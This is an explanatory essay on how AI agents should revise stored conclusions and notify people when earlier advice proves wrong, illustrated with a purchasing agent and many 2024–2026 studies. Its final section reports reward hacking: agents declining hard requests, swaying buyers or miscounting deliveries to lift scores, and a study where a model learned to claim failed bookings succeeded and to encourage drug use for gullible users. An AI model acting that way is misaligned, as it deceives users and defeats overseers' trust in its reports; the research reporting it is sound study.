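Longer reasoning nearly closed the gap for Qwen3-32B, from 67 points in its ordinary mode to less than one point when it reasoned at length before answering. But GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, still had a gap. The GPT, Llama and Qwen models in this test are no longer current, but the newer Gemma 4 31B also had gaps of 9 and 25 points on the two kinds of reasoning.

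In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) found models making the opposite mistake. In their simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Candidate B has both, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other cases another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

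Ten open-weight models all chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, their accuracy averaged 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. When they wrote a short explanation before answering, the 46.7% rose to 74.5%. In some of those explanations, the model mistakenly took B's loss of priority as a reason to exclude B altogether. Instructions to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 8.6 points on this task and by about 3 points on average across four tasks. Fine-tuning on similar cases worked much better, but the improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of problem. The models come from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families and have at most 32 billion parameters, so they are well behind the current leading models.

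Suppose the purchasing agent chose supplier A because A promised quick delivery, and A's sales representative then withdraws the promise. A may still be the best choice because it has the lowest price and a good record, but an agent like those in the study would often drop it.

Models keep refuted conclusions in one experiment and abandon sound ones in the other, possibly because they react to how directly a message is aimed at their answer. In *DERELAB*, the model has to apply a rule to see how a new fact bears on the conclusion. In the selection task, the message names the chosen candidate and takes something away from it. Neither team tested this explanation. If it's right, the purchasing agent would react too little to a notice that a port has closed and too much to a buyer's remark that supplier A has been disappointing.

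### Caving in and justified revision

Developers already train models against sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe or want. One form of sycophancy is giving up a correct answer because the user objects. When following up on its advice, a model trained this way might also ignore good evidence that the advice was wrong.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested separately whether models give in to pressure and whether they correct themselves when given evidence. When a model had answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. Before any special training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after receiving the evidence,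 averaged over four question sets.

The researchers then trained the model on pairs of responses in which the better response kept a correct answer under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the model gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often, but it also accepted justified corrections 53.7 points less often, or 48.9 points less often when the user presented the evidence as a personal claim. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training improved both behaviors. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept justified corrections worked better, but it failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The four models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none is current.

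Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors, which may explain why they are hard to separate. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) zeroed a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models. The models caved in less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

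Shapira and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the behavior of four larger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Each model read exam questions together with someone's suggested answer. Half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly, and the other half were correct answers to questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

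| Who suggested the answer | Claude Opus 5 adopted it | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A source described as reliable | 27% | 98% |

Since half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the good corrections from reliable sources, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the bad ones. A test for sycophancy alone would miss Opus 5's mistakes and strongly favor it. Instructions not to defer to the user reduced both the models' deference and their responsiveness to reliable sources, and the two drops were closely correlated. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

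However, accepting a wrong answer from a normally reliable source isn't always a mistake. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of mind should be judged by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is correct. Judging the original advice by the same standard guards against outcome bias.

A developer who wants an agent to follow up on its advice therefore needs two sets of test cases: one where the buyer insists without evidence that supplier A was a bad choice, and one where the warehouse's receiving record shows that it was. An agent could keep its recommendation in the first set just because it ignores all new information, so the developer needs the second set to check whether it responds to evidence.

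### When a stored fact reverses

An agent that accepts a correction still has to stop using the old fact. The figures Bronsdon cites, 0.21 for an agent that only adds to its memory and 0.31 for an agent with no memory, come from an experiment in *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). In a long series of tasks, the tool that worked for a given type of task changed without warning. Fixed programs chose the actions instead of a language model, so the scores differed only because of the memory. The paper's own memory system, also called TEPA, scored 0.95 after the change.

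They also derive a condition under which memory does more harm than good:

$$\xi\eta > b$$

Here $\xi$ is the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, $\eta$ is the chance that it then follows the entry, and $b$ is the benefit it gets from entries that are still correct. If an agent retrieves outdated entries on 60% of tasks and follows them half the time, they lower its accuracy by 30 points. Unless $b$ is more than 30 points, the agent would do better with no memory.

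Letting a new value overwrite the old one also scored 0.21 in this experiment, because that version saved only successful attempts. Once the remembered tool stopped working, the agent kept trying it and failing, so it never had a success to replace the entry. A purchasing agent that recorded only its good outcomes would have the same problem.

TEPA files each entry under a key, such as a type of task, and counts the results for and against it. Once a key has at least three results, TEPA revokes the entry if the recent success rate falls below 0.34. The agent no longer retrieves a revoked entry, but TEPA keeps it in an archive where people can inspect it. It can return to use if the facts change back.

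The rule works well when luck plays no part, as in the test programs, but Supplier A's deliveries involve some luck. If A is on time 80% of the time, at least two of its first three trucks will still be late about 10% of the time, and two late trucks are enough to revoke a sound entry. An agent that used this rule for suppliers would need to wait for more deliveries before revoking an entry.

Even when memory is safe, it isn't always worth having. In a test where users changed their preferences, a memory that added entries but never removed any scored 0.138 after the reversal. A version of TEPA that tests new entries before relying on them scored 0.872, only slightly above the 0.837 for no memory. On questions that require an agent to combine several facts, TEPA scored 0.04. It acts on one key at a time, so revoking supplier A's old delivery date would not change the stock plan.

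### Recording what rests on what

In 1979 Jon Doyle described the truth maintenance system, a program that handled this problem. It stored each conclusion with its justifications, meaning the facts and earlier conclusions that supported it. When a fact turned out to be false, the program followed these links to everything the fact had supported. It kept any conclusion that still had another valid justification and withdrew any that had lost its last one, along with anything that depended only on that conclusion.

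To see how such a record would help the purchasing agent, suppose the factory starts day 1 with 600 parts and uses 100 a day, so its stock lasts through day 6. Supplier A has promised a shipment for the morning of day 5. The agent concludes that the factory doesn't need to buy any other parts, so it sets the parts budget at $20,000, the price of the shipment. Then A postpones the delivery to the morning of day 9. The factory now needs 200 more parts for days 7 and 8, and a local distributor sells them for $30 each.

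| Entry | What it rests on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Supplier A's latest notice | Morning of day 5 | Morning of day 9 |
| Stock plan | Delivery date, current stock, daily use | Buy no other parts | Buy 200 parts from the distributor |
| Parts budget | Stock plan, supplier A's price, distributor's price | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| Quality of A's parts | Inspection reports | Acceptable | Acceptable |

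If the buyer can spend only $25,000 without a manager's approval, the new date means somebody has to ask the manager. Neither the stock plan nor the budget contains a false statement about supplier A, so a search of the memory for statements about the delivery date could miss both. The search might well return the note on quality, which mentions A but doesn't depend on the date.

When an agent follows the links, some of what it finds at the other end may not need to change. If A had moved the delivery only to the morning of day 7, the stock would have lasted. The agent would have reworked the stock plan, got the same answer and left the budget alone. The plan would also still have worked after the move to day 9 if the distributor had already agreed to lend the factory 200 parts.

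Later researchers extended these ideas. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a formal theory of belief change based on minimal change, the principle that someone who has to give up a belief should give up as little else as possible. In 1986 Johan de Kleer described a system that labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. With it, the agent could keep one budget for day 5 and another for day 9 while the date was in dispute.

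These methods assume that the links and contradictions are already in a form a program can use. But a language model's memory consists of sentences, so something has to recognize that "the ship leaves on Thursday now" conflicts with a delivery on day 5. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a language model for this step and fixed rules for the rest. The model compares each new piece of evidence with the stored entries and decides which entries the evidence replaces. The system then follows the links from those entries and assigns one of four states to everything it reaches. The old delivery date would become "superseded", the stock plan "needs verification" and the budget "historical only". The note on quality would stay "active".

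Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 300 questions about 100 small memories. PACMI made 3 errors, and the best rival system made 29. Most of the benefit came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated, such as a request to plan around the day 5 delivery. Without that step, PACMI got half of the questions with outdated assumptions wrong. When the researchers stopped PACMI from following the links, it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance.

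That is weak evidence for tracing dependencies, but tracing had little opportunity to help in this test. Each memory held only six entries, so the model usually saw the new evidence alongside the outdated conclusions and could reconcile them without tracing. The test also supplied the links between entries, which an agent in a real purchasing department would have to record as it worked.

### How complete the record has to be

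*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash, can keep such a record. The agent is a supply-chain assistant that receives 24 facts, such as whether a port is open or a supplier is on time. Six of the facts are wrong at first. The agent combines the facts into yes-or-no conclusions, saves these, and bases further conclusions on them. Twenty steps after each fact arrives, an audit corrects it if it was wrong.

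Correcting the facts still left errors when the old conclusion stayed in memory. On 462 questions asked after a correction, removing that conclusion raised accuracy from 0.907 to 0.996. Replacing it with an unrelated sentence of the same length raised accuracy to 0.991, so the content of the old conclusion caused most of the errors.

The damage was greater on a public benchmark that requires an agent to look up a chain of facts. Keeping a stored intermediate answer after an update had made it wrong cut GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 0.921 to 0.553, while keeping one that was still right did no harm. These comparisons involved only 38 and 24 cases respectively, but the drop in accuracy is large.

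In the supply-chain test, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong. Chae and colleagues had a model record only the entries that supported each conclusion. In five-step chains, following these records led to about half of the dependent conclusions but at least 95% of the wrong ones. A random selection with the same numbers of correct and incorrect links led to only about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

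Half of the links can be enough because a conclusion often has more support than it needs. Suppose the rule is to buy no extra stock as long as at least two of four suppliers are on schedule, and three are. Any two of those three are enough to justify not buying. Chae and colleagues call such a sufficient set a certificate. If the agent has recorded a certificate and nothing in it has changed, the conclusion still stands, whatever happens to the other suppliers. Chae and colleagues prove that recording certificates keeps the whole memory consistent, provided that the agent reasons correctly and, whenever it reworks a conclusion, looks at all the relevant facts, including those it left out of the record.

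A more obvious method, recording only the facts that would have reversed the conclusion if changed, fails in the example. If any one supplier fell behind, two would remain, so the agent would record no links. If two suppliers later fell behind, it would have no link to show that the plan needed rechecking. In the experiment, this method missed 15% to 17% of the wrong conclusions.

Selective records let the agent rework 44% to 57% fewer conclusions than a complete record did, with almost the same accuracy, but they didn't save money. In one setup, a model used about 100,000 tokens per run to record what each conclusion rested on, while reworking fewer conclusions saved at most about 2,500. The method makes more sense when each conclusion takes hours of research to rework. It saves little when each step depends on a single fact, as in the lookup benchmark, because then almost everything downstream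 changes.

### Changes that nobody announces

In these tests, the agent was told which fact had changed, but real news is often less direct. Supplier A might mention that it has closed its nearby warehouse and now ships from overseas, without mentioning the buyer's order. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict. In one of its examples, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work and, months later, about a broken leg, without ever saying that the cycling has stopped.

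*STALE* contains 400 such scenarios, spread through as much as 150,000 tokens of conversation, with three questions about each. For the cyclist, the first is whether the user still commutes by bike, the second is a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day", and the third is a request for a commuting plan for the week. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of questions correctly overall, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these totals are probably out of date, but the differences between the kinds of question are still informative.

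| Question to Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same fact changed | A related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old fact | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% |
| Asks for a plan and mentions neither fact | 71% | 55% |

The model did worst when the user's request assumed the old fact, as a busy buyer's probably would: "Schedule assembly for day 5, when A's parts arrive." It also did worse when it had to infer that one change affected something else, as the broken leg affects the commute.

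Adding a memory system didn't solve the problem. When new evidence came in, LightMem, one of the products tested, had the outdated entry among its top three matches 60.5% of the time, but it flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues then built CUPMem, which checks whether older entries are still valid as soon as new evidence arrives. It raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, from 8.7% to 68.0%, but CUPMem still got fewer than half of the open-ended requests for a plan right.

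One reason for this, according to Sun and He (2026) in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, is that a response can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas may be suited to Seattle without mentioning that the user lives there, even though the user has moved to Austin. A checker that goes through the draft claim by claim will find nothing wrong. When Sun and He had GPT-5.5 check drafts this way, it caught the outdated assumption in 88% of direct questions and in every question that took the old fact for granted, but in only 38% of open requests.

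The system therefore also works in the other direction, listing what has changed in the user's life and checking whether the draft fits each change. Each listed change needs a quotation showing the old state and a later one showing the new state. On *STALE*, the share of correct responses was 0.736, up from 0.686 with an earlier version of the system. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls, but no list of changes, reached 0.692. The system brought no improvement on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

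The purchasing agent therefore has to begin with the new delivery date and ask what would be different if it had known that date from the start. Rereading the assembly schedule for mistakes isn't enough, because the schedule may list work as starting on day 5 without mentioning supplier A.

### What over-correction costs

An agent that withdrew every conclusion that depended on a corrected fact would never leave a wrong one in place, but in the supply-chain test it would also withdraw about three sound conclusions for each wrong one. Reworking them all immediately takes only time and computing. If the agent deletes them without reworking them, the buyer loses good plans and may pay for 200 parts that the factory didn't need.

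Reworking a conclusion can also introduce new errors. The models that Park and colleagues tested often dropped a correct answer after being told that one of its supports was gone, while the models in the supply-chain test reworked their conclusions with almost no errors. Park's models still had the old answer and the withdrawal notice in their context, whereas the supply-chain agent removed the old conclusion and asked the question again. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison proves little, but it is another reason to rework advice from the current facts without showing the model its previous answer.

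Using a weak model to check for outdated assumptions can do more harm than good. When Sun and He used GPT-4o-mini for this, accuracy on questions without a conflict fell from 0.816 to 0.579 on one benchmark and from 0.600 to 0.433 on another. Stronger models made fewer such errors, but the earlier version of the system still wrongly marked 5% to 58% of facts as outdated, depending on the type of case. Requiring dated quotations cut this to at most 5%, but also reduced the share of real changes the system caught from 97.5% to 87.5%.

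But the stricter system also rewrote 80% of the error-free responses, mostly to ask the user to confirm something, and model judges rated most of these questions unnecessary. A buyer who has to confirm supplier A's address every morning will soon stop reading the questions, including the one about the delivery date. A version that intervened only when it found an outdated fact rewrote 3% of the error-free responses and scored almost as well on *STALE*, at 0.723.

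Deleting or overwriting an entry also destroys the record of what information the agent had at the time. In the PACMI test, a system that rewrote its entries in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. Someone who asks in June why the agent bought no extra parts in March needs to know that supplier A had promised day 5. If the memory shows only day 9, the agent's advice will look careless even though it was sensible given that promise.

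The agent can avoid most of these problems by marking a conclusion as doubtful until it has reworked that conclusion. It can do this freely for the stock plan, because recalculating the plan takes seconds and could save the factory two idle days. It should be slower to act on the doubt when the action is hard to undo. If the late shipment also weakens the case for a yearlong contract with supplier A, the agent should rework that case in full before anyone cancels the contract.

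## Telling people that earlier advice was wrong

An agent can revise its advice about supplier A without telling the buyer, who may be about to order again based on the old recommendation. This matters partly because people often don't notice bad advice on their own.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The researchers then measured how often the assistant persuaded people in the fifth. When participants had seen the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and assistants with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a bad record did not make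 an assistant less persuasive. A buyer with a warehouse gets some feedback from deliveries, but someone who asked about a pension may get none for decades.

### When a message is worth the interruption

As a first approximation, an agent should go back to someone unprompted when

$$p_r \times p_w \times L > c$$

Here $p_r$ is the chance that the person still relies on the advice, and $p_w$ is the chance that the advice is wrong for the decisions they still have to make. $L$ is the loss that a message could still prevent, and $c$ is the burden of the interruption.

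Suppose the buyer's next order from supplier A becomes final on Friday. The buyer may already have switched, so the agent estimates a 0.5 chance that the buyer is still relying on the earlier advice. After five late deliveries out of ten, it estimates a 0.6 chance that A is now the worse choice. If A is worse, moving the order to B would save about $2,000 in idle time. The expected benefit of a message is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $600. Reading it would take ten minutes of the buyer's time, worth perhaps $20, so the agent should send it.

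By Saturday the buyer can no longer change the order. The only option left is to borrow a few parts in case the truck is late, which might save $50. The expected benefit is now $15, so the agent should hold the news until the buyer next asks about suppliers. The evidence against A is the same on both days. An agent that waits for an eleventh delivery to be more certain may therefore give its warning too late to be useful.

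The $20 figure understates a message's cost if the agent often raises false alarms. Suppose the buyer acts on 90% of warnings at first, and each false alarm reduces that rate by a tenth of its current value. After five false alarms, the buyer acts on only 53% of warnings. If a later warning could save $5,000, the false alarms have reduced its expected savings by about $1,840, or roughly $370 each. The message about A has a 40% chance of being a false alarm, so its full cost is about $20 + 0.4 × $370 = $168. The preventable loss now has to exceed $560 to justify a message, up from $67. Friday's warning still meets that threshold, but many warnings about smaller losses no longer do.

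The lost tenth is an assumption, and the evidence for such an effect is weak. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people revised their beliefs after 10.7% of AI recommendations when the previous one had looked obviously mistaken to them, and after 22.0% otherwise. After the researchers controlled for differences between people and tasks, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point and could have been due to chance. The study was also about bad recommendations, and people may react differently to needless warnings.

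*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies agents that interrupt users with questions, and gives each agent a limited budget of interruptions. It scores the agent on its task reward minus a penalty for using the user's attention. A question with value $v$ out of 10 carries an additional penalty of $1 - v/10$, so a nearly pointless question is penalized more than a useful one of the same length. The value is the answer's expected contribution when the agent asks, so an unhelpful reply doesn't increase the penalty for a sensible question. A developer could treat corrections the same way. For example, an agent allowed two unprompted messages a month would have to save them for corrections to important advice.

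Vague reminders would waste people's limited attention. Most survey respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) already knew that AI makes mistakes. They disliked general warnings about this and preferred clear advice on how to check a result.

### Wrong, unlucky or out of date

A late truck can follow from three different histories, and the buyer needs to hear something different in each.

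| What happened | Example | What to tell the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was wrong when given | Reviews already mentioned missed dates, and the agent overlooked them | The agent made a mistake, and other advice may share it |
| The advice was sound but unlucky | The 80% estimate was well supported, and a storm closed the port | This truck is late, but A is still the better choice |
| The facts have changed | A closed its nearby warehouse in May | The advice was right until May and no longer holds |

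To tell these apart, the agent has to consider what it could have known when it gave the advice. *AdviSD* (2026), which trains one model to coach another, has a reviewer judge each piece of advice this way. The reviewer can use later events to spot a mistake, but it can't blame the adviser for not knowing something that was unavailable at the time. It also can't assume that the other model followed the advice, so good advice that the model ignored doesn't count as wrong.

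Whether an agent should send a message doesn't depend on whether anyone was at fault. When A closes its warehouse, the buyer urgently needs to know, even though nobody has made a mistake. If an agent discovers an embarrassing error in its advice about a purchase that is over and caused no trouble, under the formula it has little reason to write, unless the buyer is likely to use the same reasoning again.

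An agent scored on its record has an incentive to blame its mistakes on bad luck. The dated evidence in the recommendation log makes this harder, though it won't always show which explanation is right. If the agent can't tell which of the three happened, it should say so.

### What to put in the message

A good correction states the original claim, what has changed, how sure the agent now is, and what the person can still do. For supplier A, it might read:

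> On March 3, I recommended supplier A and estimated that 80% of its deliveries would be on time. Five of the first ten were late. I now estimate 65% for A and 70% for supplier B, so B looks slightly better, but ten deliveries is a small sample and I don't know why these were late. You can move the next order to B until noon on Friday. My assessment of A's price and quality hasn't changed.

The last sentence is easy to forget. gptme's *Proactive Correction in Agent Messages*, a rule for an agent that advises other agents, warns against just telling the recipient to ignore the last message, because the recipient won't know which parts still apply. It recommends quoting the bad advice, explaining the error in one sentence, giving the replacement and confirming whatever still stands. In one case behind the rule, an agent recommended a small, cheap model as a backup for a monitoring job, then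 withdrew the recommendation after realizing that small models are unreliable at tasks with many tool calls. The rule doesn't include a statement of confidence, which the buyer needs because the difference between 65% and 70% is a reason to reconsider a contract but not to cancel it.

Sometimes the agent will have to correct an earlier correction. If the late deliveries turn out to have had a single cause that has since been fixed, the agent should tell the buyer. Otherwise the false alarm will keep doing damage after the agent knows it was false.

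### What a correction does to trust

A company might worry that an agent that reports its own mistakes will drive users away, but there is little research on this. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the same session, an "expert" chatbot, a web page or Drew itself corrected the error. All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.79 when the expert did and 4.76 when the web page did.

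This favors having the agent itself tell people that its advice was wrong. It doesn't show that admitting an error preserves trust better than staying silent, because every participant received a correction. Drew also made only one error and corrected it within minutes.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who missed an invalid choice for some of them and made no error for the rest. Every schedule ended up correct, but people trusted advisers less if they had missed an error. An AI that caught the error gained no significant trust from doing so. The drop in trust was, if anything, largest when the adviser fixed the error without an AI, although the differences could have been due to chance. This fits poorly with a simple rule that self-correction protects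 trust.

Neither study tested an AI that comes back weeks later, once or repeatedly, with bad news about a decision someone has already made. Evidence from medicine is somewhat encouraging. *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, a systematic review, links disclosing errors to continued trust and concealing them to more lawsuits. This may not carry over to AI agents, because patients usually know their doctor and can ask questions face to face.

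Keeping trust high is also the wrong goal if the agent is often wrong. Some of Sen and Lee's participants took the correction as a sign that Drew learns from its mistakes. An agent can correct its advice without learning from the mistake, so the message should mention an improvement only if there has been one.

### Hospitals, journals and recalls

Hospitals have had rules for this decision for years. The Veterans Health Administration's *Disclosure of Adverse Events to Patients* (2012, since reissued), written for American veterans' hospitals, covers cases from one patient's drug error to a badly cleaned instrument used on thousands. For large cases, a review board considers how likely a given patient is to have been exposed and then harmed, how severe the harm would be, and whether treatment could prevent it. These factors are close to the terms of the formula. Staff don't have to tell a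 patient about a minor harm discovered after treatment has ended if it doesn't affect future health, because the news would mostly cause worry.

The board has also used a numerical guide that favors disclosure if at least one patient in 10,000 can expect an illness that needs treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Don't cover up large-scale adverse events*. The formula can give the same answer. If such an illness did $1 million worth of preventable harm, a one-in-10,000 chance of it would mean $100 of expected harm per patient, more than enough to justify a letter. The researchers whose study the article reports think the threshold may be given too much weight, since hospitals often can't measure the harm until they have started tracing patients.

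The hospital rules go further than the formula when care has led to death or serious injury. The hospital must then tell the patient or family whenever it finds out, even if nobody can undo the harm. They may want compensation or a second opinion, and they have a right to know what happened. In England, CQC's *Regulation 20* also requires health and care providers to report serious incidents as soon as reasonably practicable. *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour*, a government document, adds that they must apologize, explain what they know and provide a written record. The same exception should apply to an agent's serious mistakes. If its advice contributed to an injury or a bankruptcy, the people affected should hear about it even when the preventable loss is zero.

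Telling people that a source they relied on was wrong may achieve little. *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, reports a trial in which a program sent 246,749 emails to scientists who had cited papers that journals later withdrew. Of those who answered a survey question, 80.6% hadn't known about any of the retractions in their email. Yet over the follow-up year, the retracted papers gathered new citations at about the same rate whether or not the program had sent emails about them, possibly because many recipients had no plans to cite them again.

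*Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines* reports a trial in which Avenell, Bolland and colleagues wrote to the teams behind 86 medical reviews and guidelines that relied on retracted trials. About half had findings that would probably change without those trials. The researchers received replies about 44 publications, and a year later only 9 had been corrected. Writing to three authors instead of one brought more replies but no more corrections. Avenell and colleagues conclude that journals should mark the affected publications until their authors have dealt with the problem. By the same logic, an agent that has warned someone about its earlier advice should also flag that advice wherever it is stored, in case the person never opens the message.

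Product recalls improve on this by offering a remedy. A carmaker writes to registered owners and repairs the faulty part for free, so the owner only has to bring in the car. An agent can sometimes do something similar by including a draft order to supplier B with its correction, for the buyer to approve.

### Advice given to a million people

A hospital has a list of patients, a carmaker has a register of owners, and anyone can look up who has cited a paper, but an agent may have given the same advice to a million people without knowing which of them followed it. If 3% did, a message to everyone would reach 30,000 people who need it and 970,000 for whom it would be like a false alarm. But if the advice gave each person who followed it a one-in-10,000 risk of serious illness, about three of them would become ill if the agent sent no message.

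When a correction goes to many people, the agent can open with a condition, such as "If you ordered from supplier A after March 3", so that most of them can stop reading after one line. When little is at stake, it can wait to tell people until they return to the subject, though some never will. Hospitals face a similar decision. *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events* notes that they struggle with whether and how to notify patients when the risk is very low or uncertain.

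A mass correction can also overload supplier B, and if the correction is wrong, everyone receives the mistake at once. The veterans' hospitals let a clinician disclose a minor error directly but send cases affecting many patients through several levels of review. A similar division would suit agents, with small corrections made directly and mass corrections reviewed first.

### Watching for the outcome

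To apply the formula, the agent needs to know how the advice turned out and whether anyone still relies on it. The buyer's purchasing and receiving records contain both answers. For advice about a medicine, a debt or a divorce, the answers are in health data, bank statements and private mail. Someone who asked one question about sleep hasn't agreed to let an agent read those records, and neither have the people who write to them. The agent should count looking as a harm, and look only when the answer could change what it does next.

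*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, eight of them specifically about memory. People liked it when a companion returned to an earlier topic and were annoyed when it forgot something they had deliberately told it. They also described companions bringing up accurate memories at the wrong moment. One woman was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Another user had opened a new conversation to leave a personal matter behind.

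One interviewee wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored. Guo and colleagues therefore separate permission to keep a fact, to use it and to mention it. They interviewed a small group of companion users, and nobody asked them about tracking the results of advice. But the distinction also applies to following up on advice, which requires a further permission to look for new information. A buyer might let the agent read delivery dates but not want messages about them, or might want warnings without giving it access to the company's mail.

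The best time to ask to check outcomes is when the agent gives the advice. It can name the record it wants to check, which facts it would take from that record, who would see them and when it would stop checking. For supplier A, it could ask for only the arrival dates of the next ten deliveries. Refusing should be as easy as agreeing and shouldn't lead to worse advice. The agent should accept the gaps that refusals leave in the log.

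Guo and colleagues also point out that instructing a model to ignore a stored fact does not technically prevent it from using the fact, because the model still receives it. If the buyer refuses access to a mailbox, the developer has to withhold the mailbox itself.

The agent should delete the details it collects once they have served their purpose. One interviewee thought a week was long enough to remember a passing mood. After the tenth delivery, the agent could keep the score and discard the underlying records. But if it also deletes the buyer's name and the original advice, it can't warn the buyer about a mistake it discovers a year later. People choosing a retention period should know about this trade-off, since they differ on whether they would rather be forgotten or warned.

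Even a correct and welcome warning can reveal private information, such as when a message about an HIV drug appears on a screen that a whole family uses. The Veterans Health Administration tells staff to disclose errors in private and puts extra limits on sharing information about HIV or addiction. Guo and colleagues suggest that when a companion asks permission to raise something, the question should be easy to decline and shouldn't reveal the content. An agent could write that it has an update to a question from March and ask whether to show it. If the update concerns a dangerous drug interaction, the agent can add that the matter is urgent without naming the drug.

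## What an agent learns when it is rewarded for outcomes

A developer can also use outcomes to train the agent's weights through reinforcement learning. A program scores what happened after each piece of advice, and that score is the reward. Bad training is harder to undo than a bad lesson in memory, so the source of the reward matters a great deal.

When an agent recommends supplier A, the reward could come from the buyer, who rates the answer on reading it, so the agent is rewarded for immediate approval. The reward could instead come weeks later from the warehouse's receiving record, so the agent is rewarded for the result. Or an experienced purchasing manager could read the agent's reasoning before any truck arrives and judge whether recommending A was sensible, given what anyone knew at the time.

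### Four ways to raise the same score

Suppose the agent advises on 100 orders a month, 60 routine and 40 urgent. The suppliers it recommends deliver 54 of the routine orders and 20 of the urgent ones on time, so the agent's score is 74%. The table shows four ways to raise the score to 80%.

| Route | What the agent does | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Better advice | Finds suppliers that deliver 26 urgent orders on time instead of 20 | 80 of 100 |
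| Easier cases | Declines to advise on half of the urgent orders | 64 of 80 |
| Influence over the person | Talks six buyers into accepting later delivery dates | 80 of 100 |
| Influence over the measurement | Gets six late deliveries recorded as on time | 80 of 100 |

Only better advice gets more parts to the factory when it needs them. Other ways of raising the score are usually reward hacking, although a buyer who had set an impossible date might want to be told so. Training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, and declining a difficult request is much easier to discover than a better supplier.

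According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an assistant that offers help unasked gets feedback only when it speaks up. If the developer rewards visible acceptance, the assistant will favor easier cases, where people readily say yes, and may overlook others who would have benefited. By contrast, the forecaster that overstated supplier A's punctuality scored best because its forecast changed what buyers ordered.

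### What approval teaches

Approval is easy to collect and arrives at once. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used "Love" reactions, which users of the Meta AI chatbot could give by holding a finger on a response. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. A Love reaction usually comes too early to show whether the advice worked.

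According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training on human feedback makes models significantly more sycophantic, because the reward model gives higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views. Larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at working out those views.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and rated the model highly for encouraging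 them to give in, which it learned to do.

Williams and colleagues then made most users sensible and only a few gullible. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harm but improved the model's results on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with a second model worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The model is old, and the researchers built the settings so that manipulation would be rewarded, so the experiment can't show how often manipulation happens in products. But it shows that a test on typical users can miss it.

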